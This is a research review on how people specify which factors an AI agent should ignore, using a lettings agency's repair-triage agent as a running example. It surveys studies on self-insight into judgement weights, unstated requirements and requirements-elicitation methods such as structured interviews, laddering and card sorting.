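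In their experiment with 260 students, such conditions strongly affected whether students applied a rule. The students read that transport with its own tracks or waterways is usually reliable but that trains had become unreliable, and then decided whether to trust boats. In one group of 33, 26 students still applied the rule to boats, but only 3 did when the researchers described trains and boats as working in very similar ways. In a group of 32, 16 applied the rule when trains and boats competed strongly and 4 when they collaborated. Neither similarity nor competition appeared in the rule. "Politeness doesn't matter" is also a rule with unstated conditions, and the manager may think of the exception for threats only when a threat arrives.

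Deployers also need something to remind them to mention irrelevant factors. If the agent had no way to record a gas smell, somebody would soon complain, and the manager would notice the omission. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, looked for the expectations that people have of one another but rarely state, so that engineers could build them into robots. They found that the best places to look were studies of infants, who are still forming these expectations, and situations in which somebody breaks them. An agent that marks down rude tenants breaks such an expectation, but the manager can't tell, because they see only the message and its grade, not the grade a polite version would have received.

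Even a manager who thinks of politeness may see no reason to mention it, because people assume that a listener shares their expectations. As Leahy and Siu note, most people who see a sleeping baby will move quietly without being told. They also list the expectation that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. By that standard it would be odd to tell a new colleague to ignore surnames when grading leaks, and the colleague might take it as an accusation.

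People do readily name a factor if it has caused trouble before, or if they have learned to from the law or staff training. A manager who has dealt with a discrimination complaint, for example, will probably mention nationality early on. The inference applies mainly to factors with no such history, like the phone app.

### Do people tell an AI more?

If people leave things out because they assume the listener shares them, they might say more to a listener they think is less able to fill in the gaps. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution. Each participant chose a months-long project and wrote two briefs for it, one for a human colleague and one for an AI, with 20 minutes for each. The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175.

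All 16 participants prescribed the AI's outputs in detail, and half told it where to look for information. One of them, who was planning a home renovation, gave it a list of the city's building and planning departments. The participant explained that a human expert would not need the list: "I hired them because they know where to go". Participants expected the AI to take instructions literally and to continue when it should stop and ask, so many required it to report back at certain points.

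People therefore do seem to tell an AI listener some of what they would normally leave unsaid. But the main additions that Petridis and colleagues describe are outputs, sources, steps and check-ins, which all concern what the AI should do. A list of approved sources comes closest to a statement of what is irrelevant, since it implies that the AI should ignore other sources.

The participants were also far from typical deployers, because the researchers chose them for their extensive experience with AI tools. Someone without that experience may brief an agent much as they would brief a colleague. Nobody ran the briefs, so the study cannot show whether the extra words helped. The models participants had in mind, such as GPT-5, are now more than a year old. Petridis and colleagues expect people to relax their instructions as they come to trust these systems, which would bring back the omissions.

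### What an agent does with the gaps

A listener can misunderstand without noticing. Ferrari and colleagues describe a customer who wanted an automatic baby swing with "something that can change". The analyst thought this meant the speed of the rocking, and learned only later in the conversation that the customer meant its direction. An agent that made the same mistake might have acted on it by then.

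Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, argue that this is a general risk when AI writes software. An experienced developer may question a contradictory requirement, but an AI system may build something plausible on top of it. They write that AI "transforms ambiguity into executable behavior". They didn't test this experimentally, but *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on tasks with incomplete or ambiguous information, partly supports their claim. When the goal was missing, 80.0% of runs neither finished the task nor broke any intended constraint. When a constraint was missing, 77.5% of runs finished the task but broke that constraint.

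An agent can hardly obey a rule it has no way of knowing, so the test's design partly explains the high rate of violations. The contrast is still informative, because an agent has nothing to work towards without a goal, but a task can look complete without one of its constraints. An irrelevance statement is like a constraint in this respect. The agent can grade every repair request without being told that politeness should not count, and nothing about the task will make it stop and ask.

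Many gaps do no harm, however, because the model fills them as the deployer would have wanted. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) assembled 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated only 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. For 65% of the requirements, at least one combination of model and prompt reached this strict standard. Stronger models met unstated requirements more often, and all the models tested date from early 2025 or before, so current ones probably do better.

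Yang and colleagues also found that people are poor judges of what they need to tell a model. When the researchers left out requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, the models met 65.2% of them anyway. As the list of stated requirements grew, the models' accuracy on them fell by up to 19%, so a manager who tried to list every irrelevant factor could make the agent worse at following the instructions that matter.

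The models reliably met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format but only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather when it is relevant. Irrelevance statements may well vary in the same way. A model can probably guess that spelling should not affect the urgency of a leak, since that holds for almost any agency. It is less likely to guess that rent should be ignored but that a repair contract, which only some tenants have, should count. Even a correct guess may not last through a model update, since large drops in performance after an update were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

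Agents did less well when they had to discover the unstated limits. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which a simple request concealed a complication, such as a privacy boundary or the risk of a catastrophic mistake. The agents could find these complications by exploring their surroundings, but the best model passed only 48.3% of the scenarios. The test dates from February 2026, so newer models may well pass more.

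Getting better at guessing what deployers leave unsaid solves only part of the problem with irrelevant factors. A travel agent that identifies visa rules as relevant can simply mention them, but an agent can have the information that a factor should not count and still be swayed by it. Allouah and colleagues' shopping agents were swayed by position even after an explicit instruction to ignore it. If the manager leaves out politeness because any sensible reader would disregard it, the agent may well give the right answer when asked about politeness and still mark down rude tenants. The error would go unnoticed because nobody would have thought to test for it.

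## How accurately do people say what should not matter?

A good question can bring a factor to the lettings manager's attention, but the manager may still judge it wrongly. Calling the hour of sending irrelevant would be a false irrelevance. Insisting that politeness should count would be a missed irrelevance, and so would forgetting to mention politeness.

A false irrelevance usually costs more than a missed one. Suppose the agency receives 5,000 repair requests a year, and in ten of them the hour is the only sign of a burst pipe. An agent that ignores the hour grades all ten "routine". If each delay adds £4,000 of water damage, the error costs £40,000. Suppose also that 600 messages are rude and that the agent gives 7% of them a lower grade because of their tone. Those 42 tenants wait longer than they should, and if each delay costs £150, the missed irrelevance costs £6,300.

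These figures are invented, but the difference has a general cause. Wrongly calling a factor irrelevant removes a clue in exactly the cases that need it. Failing to mention an irrelevant factor does harm only if the factor sways the agent, and a good model may disregard politeness without instructions. Tests are also more likely to catch the second error, because the designer's standard tests may happen to include politeness even if the manager never mentioned it. But if a test is built on the false statement about the hour, the agent passes by giving the same grade at 2 a.m. as at 2 p.m., which is the very fault the test should catch.

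Failing to say that something should not matter can also be the more harmful mistake. If nobody tells the agent to ignore surnames and it grades tenants with foreign names lower, the same people lose out repeatedly, and the agency may be breaking the law.

### Checking what people say against what they do

Psychologists use a method called policy capturing to check people's accounts of their own judgements. A person judges many cases that differ in several known factors. The researcher then uses statistical regression to find the weights that best reproduce the judgements, and compares them with the weights the person states.

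Suppose the lettings manager scores the urgency of eight repair requests from 0 to 10. The requests cover every combination of three factors: whether water is leaking, whether a baby or a frail person lives in the flat, and whether the message is polite.

| Request | Rude message | Polite message |
|---|---|---|
| No leak, nobody vulnerable | 1 | 2 |
| No leak, someone vulnerable | 3 | 5 |
| Leak, nobody vulnerable | 6 | 7 |
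| Leak, someone vulnerable | 8 | 10 |

The regression gives

score = 0.75 + 5 × leak + 2.5 × vulnerable + 1.5 × polite

where each factor is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With every combination present, each weight is simply the difference between two averages. The polite messages average 6 and the rude ones 4.5, so politeness is worth 1.5 points. The equation comes within a quarter of a point of every score.

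The researcher then asks the manager to divide 100 points among the factors by how much each one counted. The manager gives 60 to the leak, 40 to vulnerability and none to politeness. On the same scale, the fitted weights are about 56, 28 and 17.

Researchers usually summarise the match between stated and fitted weights as a correlation, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Here it is 0.91. The correlation is high because the manager knew that the leak counted most and politeness least, although politeness was supposed to count for nothing. A high correlation can therefore hide the kind of error that matters for an irrelevance statement, where a factor has some weight when it should have none.

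### How well people know their own judgements

Early results were discouraging. In 1971, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein noted "serious discrepancies" between the weights people stated and the weights that fitted their judgements. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) reviews this work and later research. People tended to overstate the importance of minor factors and understate that of major ones. When 13 professional stockbrokers chose stocks using eight factors, their stated and fitted weights correlated at only 0.34. Each factor was the most important according to at least one broker.

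Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty suspected that people know more about their judgements than they can put into numbers. In a 1989 paper and again in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), they showed people several sets of weights and asked them to pick out their own. People did this so well that Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight". In the same experiments, the usual comparison of stated and fitted weights gave poor to moderate results. However, some participants said they had recognised numbers they had written down earlier, which takes memory rather than insight.

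Harries and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, made that explanation less likely by waiting ten months before testing whether doctors could recognize their own weights. The 32 family doctors had first decided whether to prescribe drugs, such as those that lower blood fats, for 130 imaginary patients described by 13 factors. After the wait, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights, one of them their own, and chose the three that seemed closest to how they prescribed. They included their own chart 48% of the time, against 25% by chance. With charts of stated weights, the figure was 50%. The doctors had some insight, but about half missed their own chart even with three guesses.

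Part of the mismatch in older studies comes from the way researchers asked. Newell and Shanks point out that people often gave their weights only once, after judging hundreds of cases, which gave them time to forget. In an experiment by Lagnado and colleagues (2006), participants instead rated, after every prediction, how much they had relied on each factor, and these ratings agreed well with the fitted weights. The form of the question also matters. In another study, the policies that flight instructors described in structured interviews predicted their judgements better than the fitted weights did for 12 of the 19 instructors.

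The regression can also be at fault. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, argues that a mismatch may mean the researcher has described the person's judgement badly. A manager who checks first for gas, then for water, and stops if either is present does not add up weights. Newell and Shanks give the example of a doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs because they usually occur together. If the researcher invents patients who have only one of them, the doctor may rely on one sign in some cases and the other in others. The regression will then give each a moderate weight, although the doctor truthfully calls both very important.

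More recent experiments allow for the possibility that people choose in different ways. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), by Morris, Carlson and colleagues, reports studies in which people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices, including one in which a single attribute decides everything. Only 40% of participants chose the way a standard regression assumes. The correlation between stated and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. On average, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes.

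Morris and colleagues showed the choices to other participants and paid them to work out the weights. These observers did worse than the people who had made the choices, so those people were not just guessing from what they had chosen. But their accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits the researchers measured reliably predicted it. People who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate, so a manager's confidence is little help in deciding whether to trust their answers.

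*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) found much less insight when people chose schools. Participants made 14 choices, each among three imaginary high schools, and then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each of seven attributes. Average correlations between these stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across four studies. Imprecision in the fitted weights explains only part of the mismatch, since simulated participants with perfect self-knowledge reached about 0.79. If participants had followed their stated weights, 16% to 21% of their choices would have been different. Parents of high-school-aged children did no better than a general sample.

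The two sets of correlations measure slightly different things. Morris and colleagues tested whether the attributes each person rated highly were the ones that counted most in that person's choices. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each attribute, whether the people who claimed to give it more weight than others did actually gave it more. A parent could know that the graduation rate matters more to them than other parents' reviews, without knowing whether it matters more to them than to another parent. Cash and Oppenheimer also had far fewer choices from which to estimate each person's weights. The small number of choices is probably also a problem in Farber (2026), a student thesis in which 471 people made 27 food choices. Only 12.9% of them ranked highest the factors that counted most in their choices.

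An older study by Evans and colleagues (2003) comes closer to the question of irrelevance. Participants predicted how suitable imaginary job candidates were from the results of ability tests, some of which did not affect the answer. They learned from feedback over 80 to 100 predictions and later rated how relevant each test was. In the second experiment, their ratings distinguished the relevant tests from the irrelevant ones in only one of three tasks. Newell and Shanks think the procedure made this hard, because participants gave their ratings after 40 more predictions without feedback, and the tests had the same labels, A to F, in every task, so they were easy to mix up.

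Overall, people know a fair amount about what sways them when the factors are few and in plain view. The lettings manager is in a worse position, because tone is spread throughout a message, and Morris and colleagues warn that a factor may be harder to notice when it is not an entry in a table.

### What sways people and what should

All of these studies are about what did influence a person. A deployer has to say what should influence an agent, and people can be right about that even if they are wrong about what influenced them. In the worked example, the manager's claim to have given politeness no weight was false. The manager could still be right that politeness should have no weight, because the scores show only that the manager did not follow that rule.

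An experiment on shopping illustrates the difference. In the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to pick the pair on the far right, but denied that its position had influenced them. Newell and Shanks defend this denial by pointing out that someone who looks from left to right, and switches to the next pair whenever it seems no worse than the last, will end up on the right without considering position. Whether or not the denial was accurate, "position should not matter" is a correct rule for a shopping agent.

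Researchers have mostly not studied such rules, perhaps because nobody has correct answers to check them against. Morris and colleagues asked participants whether they thought people should use each strategy, but did not analyse the answers in their paper. Cash and Oppenheimer came a little closer by also asking participants to rate how important each school attribute was to them, from 1 to 9. In their first three studies, these ratings correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.4, compared with about 0.5 for the percentages people stated. We would expect this gap if people sometimes fail to choose by their own values, but a rougher scale could also produce it, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

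This distinction matters if a designer skips the questions and trains the agent on the manager's past decisions instead. An agent trained on the eight scores above would learn to add 1.5 points for politeness. More data would not help, because averaging over many decisions removes random inconsistencies, such as the quarter-point variations in the manager's scores, but keeps a consistent bias such as the effect of politeness.

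Designers can still use past decisions to find questions to ask. A designer who finds the 1.5 points can ask the manager whether polite tenants ought to get them. The manager may be embarrassed and say no, which gives the designer an irrelevance statement that might not have come up in an interview. Or the manager may explain that, at this agency, tenants who write politely have usually tried to fix the fault themselves first. In that case the agent should probably look for signs of an attempted repair and still ignore politeness.

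People may also misreport sensitive attitudes and behaviour to seem more acceptable, according to *The Social Desirability Atlas* (2025), a review of survey research. Sometimes this does no harm. A manager who favours one landlord may say that landlords are irrelevant because it is the proper thing to say, and that is still the right rule for the agent. But the acceptable answer can also rule out something that should matter. "A tenant's age should never matter" sounds fair, but it would prevent the agent from treating a broken boiler as more urgent when the tenant is 90.

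### How mistakes get into requirements

Requirements engineers know a lot about what goes wrong when people say what they want a system to do. For *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016), Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 228 companies in 10 countries, most of them in 2014 and 2015. Each company's representative chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21. Incomplete or hidden requirements were the most common choice, at 109 companies (48%), and 43 companies said this problem had caused projects to fail. Poor communication with the customer followed at 41%, and 33% chose requirements so abstract that people could read them in several ways.

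The researchers also asked an open question about what caused these problems. They collected 91 causes of incomplete or hidden requirements, which were too varied for any single remedy to remove most of the problem. Weak qualifications and lack of experience among the people handling requirements each accounted for about 9%, and time pressure for about 5%. Poor elicitation techniques, overly abstract specifications, missing checks for completeness and customers who did not understand their own business each accounted for about 4%.

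These are the respondents' opinions, and the survey did not ask their customers. *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues, 2016) describes the Brazilian respondents, who made up about a third of the total. Of the 71 who gave their role, 32 were project managers and 8 were business analysts. Still, the respondents could have blamed the customer, but the causes they named most often were shortcomings on their own side.

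The survey is more informative about missed irrelevance than about false irrelevance. Failing to say that something is irrelevant is an omission, just like failing to state a requirement. The survey's list of 21 problems had no separate entry for requirements that are clear, consistent and wrong, so the results don't show how common such requirements are.

To see how false irrelevances arise, it helps to look at kinds of human error. The psychologist James Reason distinguished slips, where someone has the right intention but does something else, from lapses, where someone forgets a step, and mistakes, where the intention itself is wrong. Software researchers have applied the same division to requirements. The interviewer can introduce errors as well, especially an inexperienced one. At the lettings agency, these faults might look like this:

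| Fault | Example | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The manager means to exclude rent but ticks "tenant's record", which includes the four-hour repair contract | False irrelevance |
| Lapse | The manager intends to mention politeness and forgets | Missed irrelevance |
| Mistake | The manager believes that people who write at night simply work late | False irrelevance |
| Forgotten exception | "Politeness never matters", with nothing about threats to staff | False irrelevance |
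| Wording that is too broad | "Ignore anything personal about the tenant", which covers a newborn baby | False irrelevance |
| Question not asked | The interviewer never brings up the old property codes | Missed irrelevance |
| Leading question | "The time of day doesn't matter, does it?" | False irrelevance |

A manager who forgets a whole statement misses an irrelevance, but one who forgets an exception to a statement creates a false irrelevance. Abstract requirements are dangerous because they can also leave out exceptions. A vague request for a new feature usually leads to more questions, because the programmer can't build it yet, but an agent can easily carry out "Ignore anything personal" literally without asking any.

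The table also suggests a trade-off, because silence leads to missed irrelevances but most false irrelevances come from statements. An interviewer who hurries the manager through a list of 100 factors, asking for a yes or no to each, will probably collect more irrelevance statements and miss fewer irrelevances. But some of the extra statements will be false, and these are usually the more serious errors. An elicitation method should therefore be judged on both kinds of error, not only on how many statements it produces.

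### Experts and people without training in AI

AI specialists may not specify an agent's task more accurately than deployers do. The evidence is thin, but it gives little support to the idea that expertise prevents errors. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested two ways of telling an agent what to do, goals and reward functions, with participants who were mostly new to AI. A goal is a list of facts that should be true when the agent finishes. A reward function assigns points to what the agent does in various situations, and the agent tries to collect as many points as possible.

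In the main experiment, 15 participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. For each video, they had to write a goal and a reward function that would make the agent behave as shown. They chose from a short list of facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and entered points in a table. Only 8 of the 45 goals were correct, compared with 21 of the 45 reward functions.

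Participants did poorly on goals because they often included facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it had put down by the end. When the researchers made new videos that highlighted when each fact stopped being true, five new participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 reward functions right. In another version with simpler rewards, both scores were 10 out of 15. Rani and colleagues conclude that people without AI training are about as good at writing rewards as at writing goals, but the experiments had too few participants to detect a modest difference.

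People more often put too much in than left things out, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Three quarters of the incorrect goals in the main experiment contained facts that did not belong there, and hardly any merely lacked a fact. Many of the correct answers also contained more than they needed. Adding an unnecessary condition resembles failing to say that something is irrelevant, because the agent then treats something as important that should make no difference. If deployers have the same habit, they will tend towards the less harmful of the two errors. But the participants could see all six or seven facts in each task, and no one at the lettings agency has such a list. They were also reproducing behaviour chosen by the researchers, so the study cannot show how well people express their own wishes.

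Participants found goals easier than reward functions and spent less time on them, an average of 82 seconds compared with 149, but they were no more accurate with goals. How easy they found the task was a poor indicator of their accuracy, as was how insightful they considered themselves.

Even experts in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, often write faulty reward functions, according to Booth and others (2023), whom Rani and colleagues cite. Experts commonly write a reward function by trial and error, changing the rewards until the agent they are testing behaves well. The result may suit that agent but still describe the task badly. Experts and non-experts did not do the same tasks in these studies, so the results don't show which group does better. Experience with the subject matter doesn't guarantee self-knowledge, as the stockbrokers and the parents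 showed.

People did much better at reading specifications than at writing them. Rani and colleagues gave another 15 participants a finished goal or reward function and asked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They chose correctly 93% of the time for goals and 91% for reward functions, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Choosing among three videos is easier than filling in a blank table. Even so, a manager who would readily agree that the time of day doesn't matter might object on seeing the message "water in the kitchen, please come", sent at 2 a.m., graded "routine".

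## Which methods from requirements engineering carry over?

A lettings manager who has to say what an agent should ignore can forget a factor or misjudge it, and the way somebody asks can make either error more or less likely. Requirements engineers have hundreds of techniques and approaches to choose from, according to Zowghi and Coulin's *Requirements Elicitation*, and many come from the social sciences. Researchers have compared some of them in experiments, measuring how much information each method produced about what a system should do, and sometimes how long it took or how hard it was to use. They did not measure whether people correctly identified what the system should ignore, so their results are only indirect evidence about which methods would help with that.

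### What the comparisons found

*Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the early experiments and concluded that interviews were among the most effective methods, preferably structured interviews, which follow prepared questions. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud (voicing one's thoughts while working) tended to do worse. The interviewer's experience made no clear difference. Davis and colleagues called the findings preliminary because researchers had repeated few of the experiments.

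Dieste and Juristo's *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (2011), a later report on the same review, shows how thin the evidence is. The 30 studies tested 43 techniques on 50 measures, which makes 2,150 possible combinations, but produced only 100 results. Dieste and Juristo drew 17 conclusions from these, all about interviewing, laddering, sorting and thinking aloud. In laddering, the interviewer keeps asking for the reasons behind an answer, or for its parts, and arranges the replies in a hierarchy.

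*Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, 2008) added 13 studies from nine publications, though only three of the publications contributed to the conclusions. Interviews still performed best overall. Laddering gathered fuller information than sorting but was harder to apply than an unstructured interview, which is closer to an ordinary conversation. Scaling techniques, in which people place things on a scale, were also harder to apply than unstructured interviews, and less efficient.

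Researchers usually pool experiments with meta-analysis, which averages the size of an effect across studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. It requires several experiments on the same comparison, with means and variances, and these papers seldom met either requirement. Dieste and colleagues therefore counted studies instead. Two studies supported the claim that laddering gathers fuller information than sorting, and one found no difference. To have enough studies to count, the team also grouped similar methods, for example by treating a technique that divides things into two groups at every step as a form of laddering.

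Counting studies is a weak way to combine evidence. It gives small experiments the same weight as large ones, and slight differences the same weight as huge ones. It can also hide a real effect. Suppose laddering does beat sorting, but each experiment is small and has only a 40% chance of detecting this. A reviewer who accepts the claim only if most studies support it will accept it 35% of the time with three studies and 21% with fifteen, so more evidence makes the right conclusion less likely. Agreement between studies can also mean little. Four of the nine conclusions in the 2008 update rest on the same two papers about attribute elicitation, a marketing task in which people name the features of a product.

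The reviews also leave out group techniques, which many practitioners use. Dieste and colleagues covered techniques for questioning one person at a time and left group techniques for later work. For *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation*, Palomares, Franch and colleagues (2021) interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish IT companies and found that group meetings and workshops were the most popular kind of technique, except in small projects.

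### The wording of the question

Two structured interviews can produce very different amounts of information. In *Directed Questions for Structured Interviews in Requirements Determination*, Rogich and Browne (1998) asked 45 adults who used computers at work what an online grocery shop would need, at a time when such shops were rare. Each person answered one of three question sets of about equal length. The first consisted of who, what, when, where, how and why questions. The second followed a theory of how people organise knowledge. The third, which Rogich and Browne wrote themselves, covered the shop's goals, processes, tasks and data, and included prompts to counter overconfidence and the habit of mentioning only what comes easily to mind.

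| Average per person | Who, what, when… | Theory of knowledge | Task-based questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 30.8 | 40.9 | 66.3 |
| General topics | 7.1 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Detailed topics | 3.1 | 6.2 | 19.3 |

The task-based questions produced more than twice as many requirements as the plain ones, but the differences in the number of general topics were small enough to be chance. All three groups also emphasised much the same topics. So the task-based questions brought out more detail about subjects that people would have raised anyway. If that holds at the lettings agency, a well-made set of general questions would get the manager to say far more about leaks and plumbers, but the manager might never mention the tone of a message. *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation* (Browne and Rogich, 2001) reports the same advantage for task-based questions, but apparently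 from the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

*Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* (Aranda, Dieste and Juristo, 2024) summarises several experiments. Pitts and Browne had 54 professional analysts conduct an unstructured interview and then a second one with prepared prompts. Prompts designed to overcome the analysts' mental obstacles produced more requirements, and more complete ones, than general prompts did. Agarwal and Tanniru prepared an interview from a model of how businesses make decisions. Beginners who used it collected more decision rules than experienced analysts who improvised. Wilt found that questions about procedures brought out more knowledge of procedures than other questions did, at least where the subject was not already mostly procedural. People seem to give the kind of information they are asked for, which is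 a reason to ask directly what the agent should ignore.

Aranda and colleagues ran their own experiments on improvised interviews with 134 participants, most of them master's students. In the main series, participants interviewed a client for half an hour about a battery-recycling system or a messaging system and then wrote a report. The researchers checked each report against a full list of about 50 concepts, processes and requirements for that system. The reports concentrated on a few central things, such as the batteries and the sorting machine. Most interviewers missed 44% of the items in the recycling system, and the experienced ones missed much the same items as the beginners. Aranda and colleagues suggest that interviewers start with what is central and move to closely related things, but rarely jump to something remote. If so, an interview about repairs would start with the burst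 pipe and be unlikely to reach the tenant's surname or the phone app.

The interview was only part of the problem. In two further experiments, 24 participants listened to a recording that described every item, so the results did not depend on what they asked. Their written reports contained 35% of the items for messaging and 56% for recycling. When they then answered a questionnaire about the same material, they identified 71% and 67%. The questionnaire may have reminded them of some items, and the groups were small, but people evidently learned things that they did not write down. An interviewer at the lettings agency could reduce this loss by filling in a form during the conversation, with a space for each of the four parts of an irrelevance statement.

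### Does it help to know the trade?

An interviewer who has worked in lettings will know about emergency lines and four-hour contracts. In *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews*, Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi (2012) studied final-year students who interviewed classmates playing customers and, later, real customers. The researchers counted specific questions, such as what happens when a reader returns a library book late, and general ones that would suit almost any system. With real customers, teams that knew the field asked an average of 4.67 specific questions, and teams that did not asked 1.00. With classmates, the averages were 2.57 and 1.68. The number of general questions did not differ significantly.

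Knowledge also had a drawback, because some of the knowledgeable students skipped questions whose answers seemed trivial. One realised afterwards that they had "basically decided the answer for the customer". Hadar and colleagues also interviewed five experienced analysts, four of whom agreed that this happens. One admitted to sometimes cutting customers off mid-sentence. It is unclear from the study whether the benefit outweighs the drawback, since the researchers counted the questions but did not measure the quality of the answers.

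Aranda, Dieste and Juristo measured the results of interviews more directly in *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*. They had students interview clients about familiar and unfamiliar subjects and measured how much of each subject the students captured. Familiarity helped slightly, but the effect was statistically significant only when two experiments were combined. Who answered the questions made a larger difference. Aranda, Dieste and colleagues (2023) then studied years of experience in 12 experiments with 124 participants, reported in *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*. No kind of experience made a difference on unfamiliar subjects. On familiar ones, interviewing experience seemed to help and general professional experience seemed to hurt, though neither result was quite significant.

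An outsider might notice what insiders take for granted. Niknafs makes this argument in *The Impact of Domain Knowledge on the Effectiveness of Requirements Engineering Activities*, a thesis on how to mix people who know a field with people who don't. An early analysis of its experiments with brainstorming teams suggested that outsiders increased the number of ideas, but the mix had no significant effect in the combined data from 40 teams.

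These modest effects may understate how much an interviewer's knowledge of the trade matters when the goal is to learn what is irrelevant. Many irrelevance statements answer questions that sound silly to anyone in the trade, such as whether a spelling mistake makes a leak less urgent, so an interviewer from the trade is likely to skip them. An outsider may accept the answer that the time a message is sent doesn't matter, because they don't know what a vague message at 2 a.m. usually means. A written list of factors, checked beforehand by someone who knows lettings, would help both.

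### Asking from a list, and asking why

How well each method suits irrelevance is a matter of inference, since the experiments measured something else. The structured interview has the best evidence behind it and the most obvious use. Its weakness, as Zowghi and Coulin point out, is that it works only if somebody knows the right questions beforehand. For an agent, the designer can supply many of them. The designer can list every field in the record that the agent reads, and add properties of the message that have swayed other agents, such as its tone, length and order. The interviewer then puts the same questions to the manager about each factor:

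- "Should the tone of a message ever change the grade? When?"
- "If we rewrote a message to be rude, which facts would have to stay in it?"
- "Suppose we rewrote 100 messages like that. How many changed grades would you put up with?"

The answers supply the factor, the scope, the facts that stay fixed and the tolerance. This method elicits a tolerance more directly than any other available method, although the manager may have little basis for choosing a number and may need to hear the consequences of a wrong grade.

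A list cannot include what the designer has never heard of, such as the agency's old property codes, so the interviewer should finish with an open question: "What do new staff take seriously that you have learned to ignore?" This asks the manager to identify what is irrelevant by recalling something they have probably seen happen.

Requirements engineers' habit of collecting extra requirements does not carry over. Zowghi and Coulin write that collecting a few unnecessary requirements at first is always better than collecting too few. An unnecessary feature costs money but can be dropped later, whereas an unnecessary irrelevance statement may remove a clue that the agent needs. So the interviewer should accept "it depends" and "I don't know" as answers, and should challenge every "never". To do this, the interviewer could adapt Rogich and Browne's prompts against overconfidence and ask, "Can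 you remember a request where the hour told you something about the fault?"

Laddering is useful when the manager says that a factor matters sometimes. Suppose the manager would raise the grade of a request from a tenant aged 90. The interviewer asks, "Why does age matter here?" The manager replies that an old person without heating can become dangerously cold. The interviewer then asks, "Are there repairs where that wouldn't apply?" and the manager names a loose door handle. The interviewer now knows that age matters for heating failures but not for door handles. The interviewer has also learned why, and the same reason would apply equally to a newborn baby.

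Laddering can also show when a factor stands in for something else, for instance if the manager values politeness only as a sign that the tenant has already attempted a repair. But people can invent reasons when pressed, and a few rounds of "why" about spelling would be tedious. Laddering does not set a tolerance, and it works best on the few factors that the structured interview leaves unsettled.

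### Sorting and comparing requests

In card sorting, a person puts cards into piles and explains the piles. The cards could name factors, which the manager would sort into "should count", "should not count" and "depends". This is quick, but it adds little to the structured interview and leaves less room for explanation. In a more promising version, the manager sorts 20 or 30 real repair requests, putting together those they would treat the same way, and is then asked, "What differences between the requests in this pile did you ignore?" If a curt message and a charming one are in the same pile, the manager can see that tone didn't affect how they sorted them.

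That version yields factors and some hints about scope, since a factor may vary freely in one pile and not in another. The choice of cards limits what can come up. In a study by Engelbrektsson, described by Aranda and colleagues, focus groups discussed the design of a new tram. Groups that saw slides talked more about the entrance and doors than groups that saw the tram itself, possibly because some of the slides emphasised its steep steps. Similarly, if no card showed a 2 a.m. message, the manager would have no prompt to think about the hour. Sorting did worse than interviews in the reviews, so it is better used to start a conversation than to replace one.

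The repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly devised in the 1950s, is a more elaborate way of comparing cases. The interviewer shows three requests and asks, "How are two of these alike, and different from the third?" The manager might answer that two could cause damage overnight and the third could not. That distinction becomes a scale. The manager rates all the requests on it, then compares another three. After several rounds, the interviewer has a table of requests and ratings, with the distinctions in the manager's own words.

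The grid is a good way to learn what matters to somebody who finds it hard to explain. It is less suited to finding what doesn't matter, because the manager will name differences that seem meaningful and leave out the rest. The interviewer could instead ask which differences between the three requests a sensible person would ignore, but then using three requests adds little to a simple comparison. The ratings also take time. The grid is probably one of the scaling techniques that Dieste and colleagues found harder and less efficient than unstructured interviews.

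### Watching the manager work

An interviewer can also sit beside the manager for a morning and ask about what the manager does: "You looked at the photo and skipped the first paragraph. What was in it that you didn't need?" Observation can reveal things people leave out of interviews, as the researchers who followed ship surveyors found. At the agency, it might uncover the property codes, because the manager's eyes would pass over them every few minutes.

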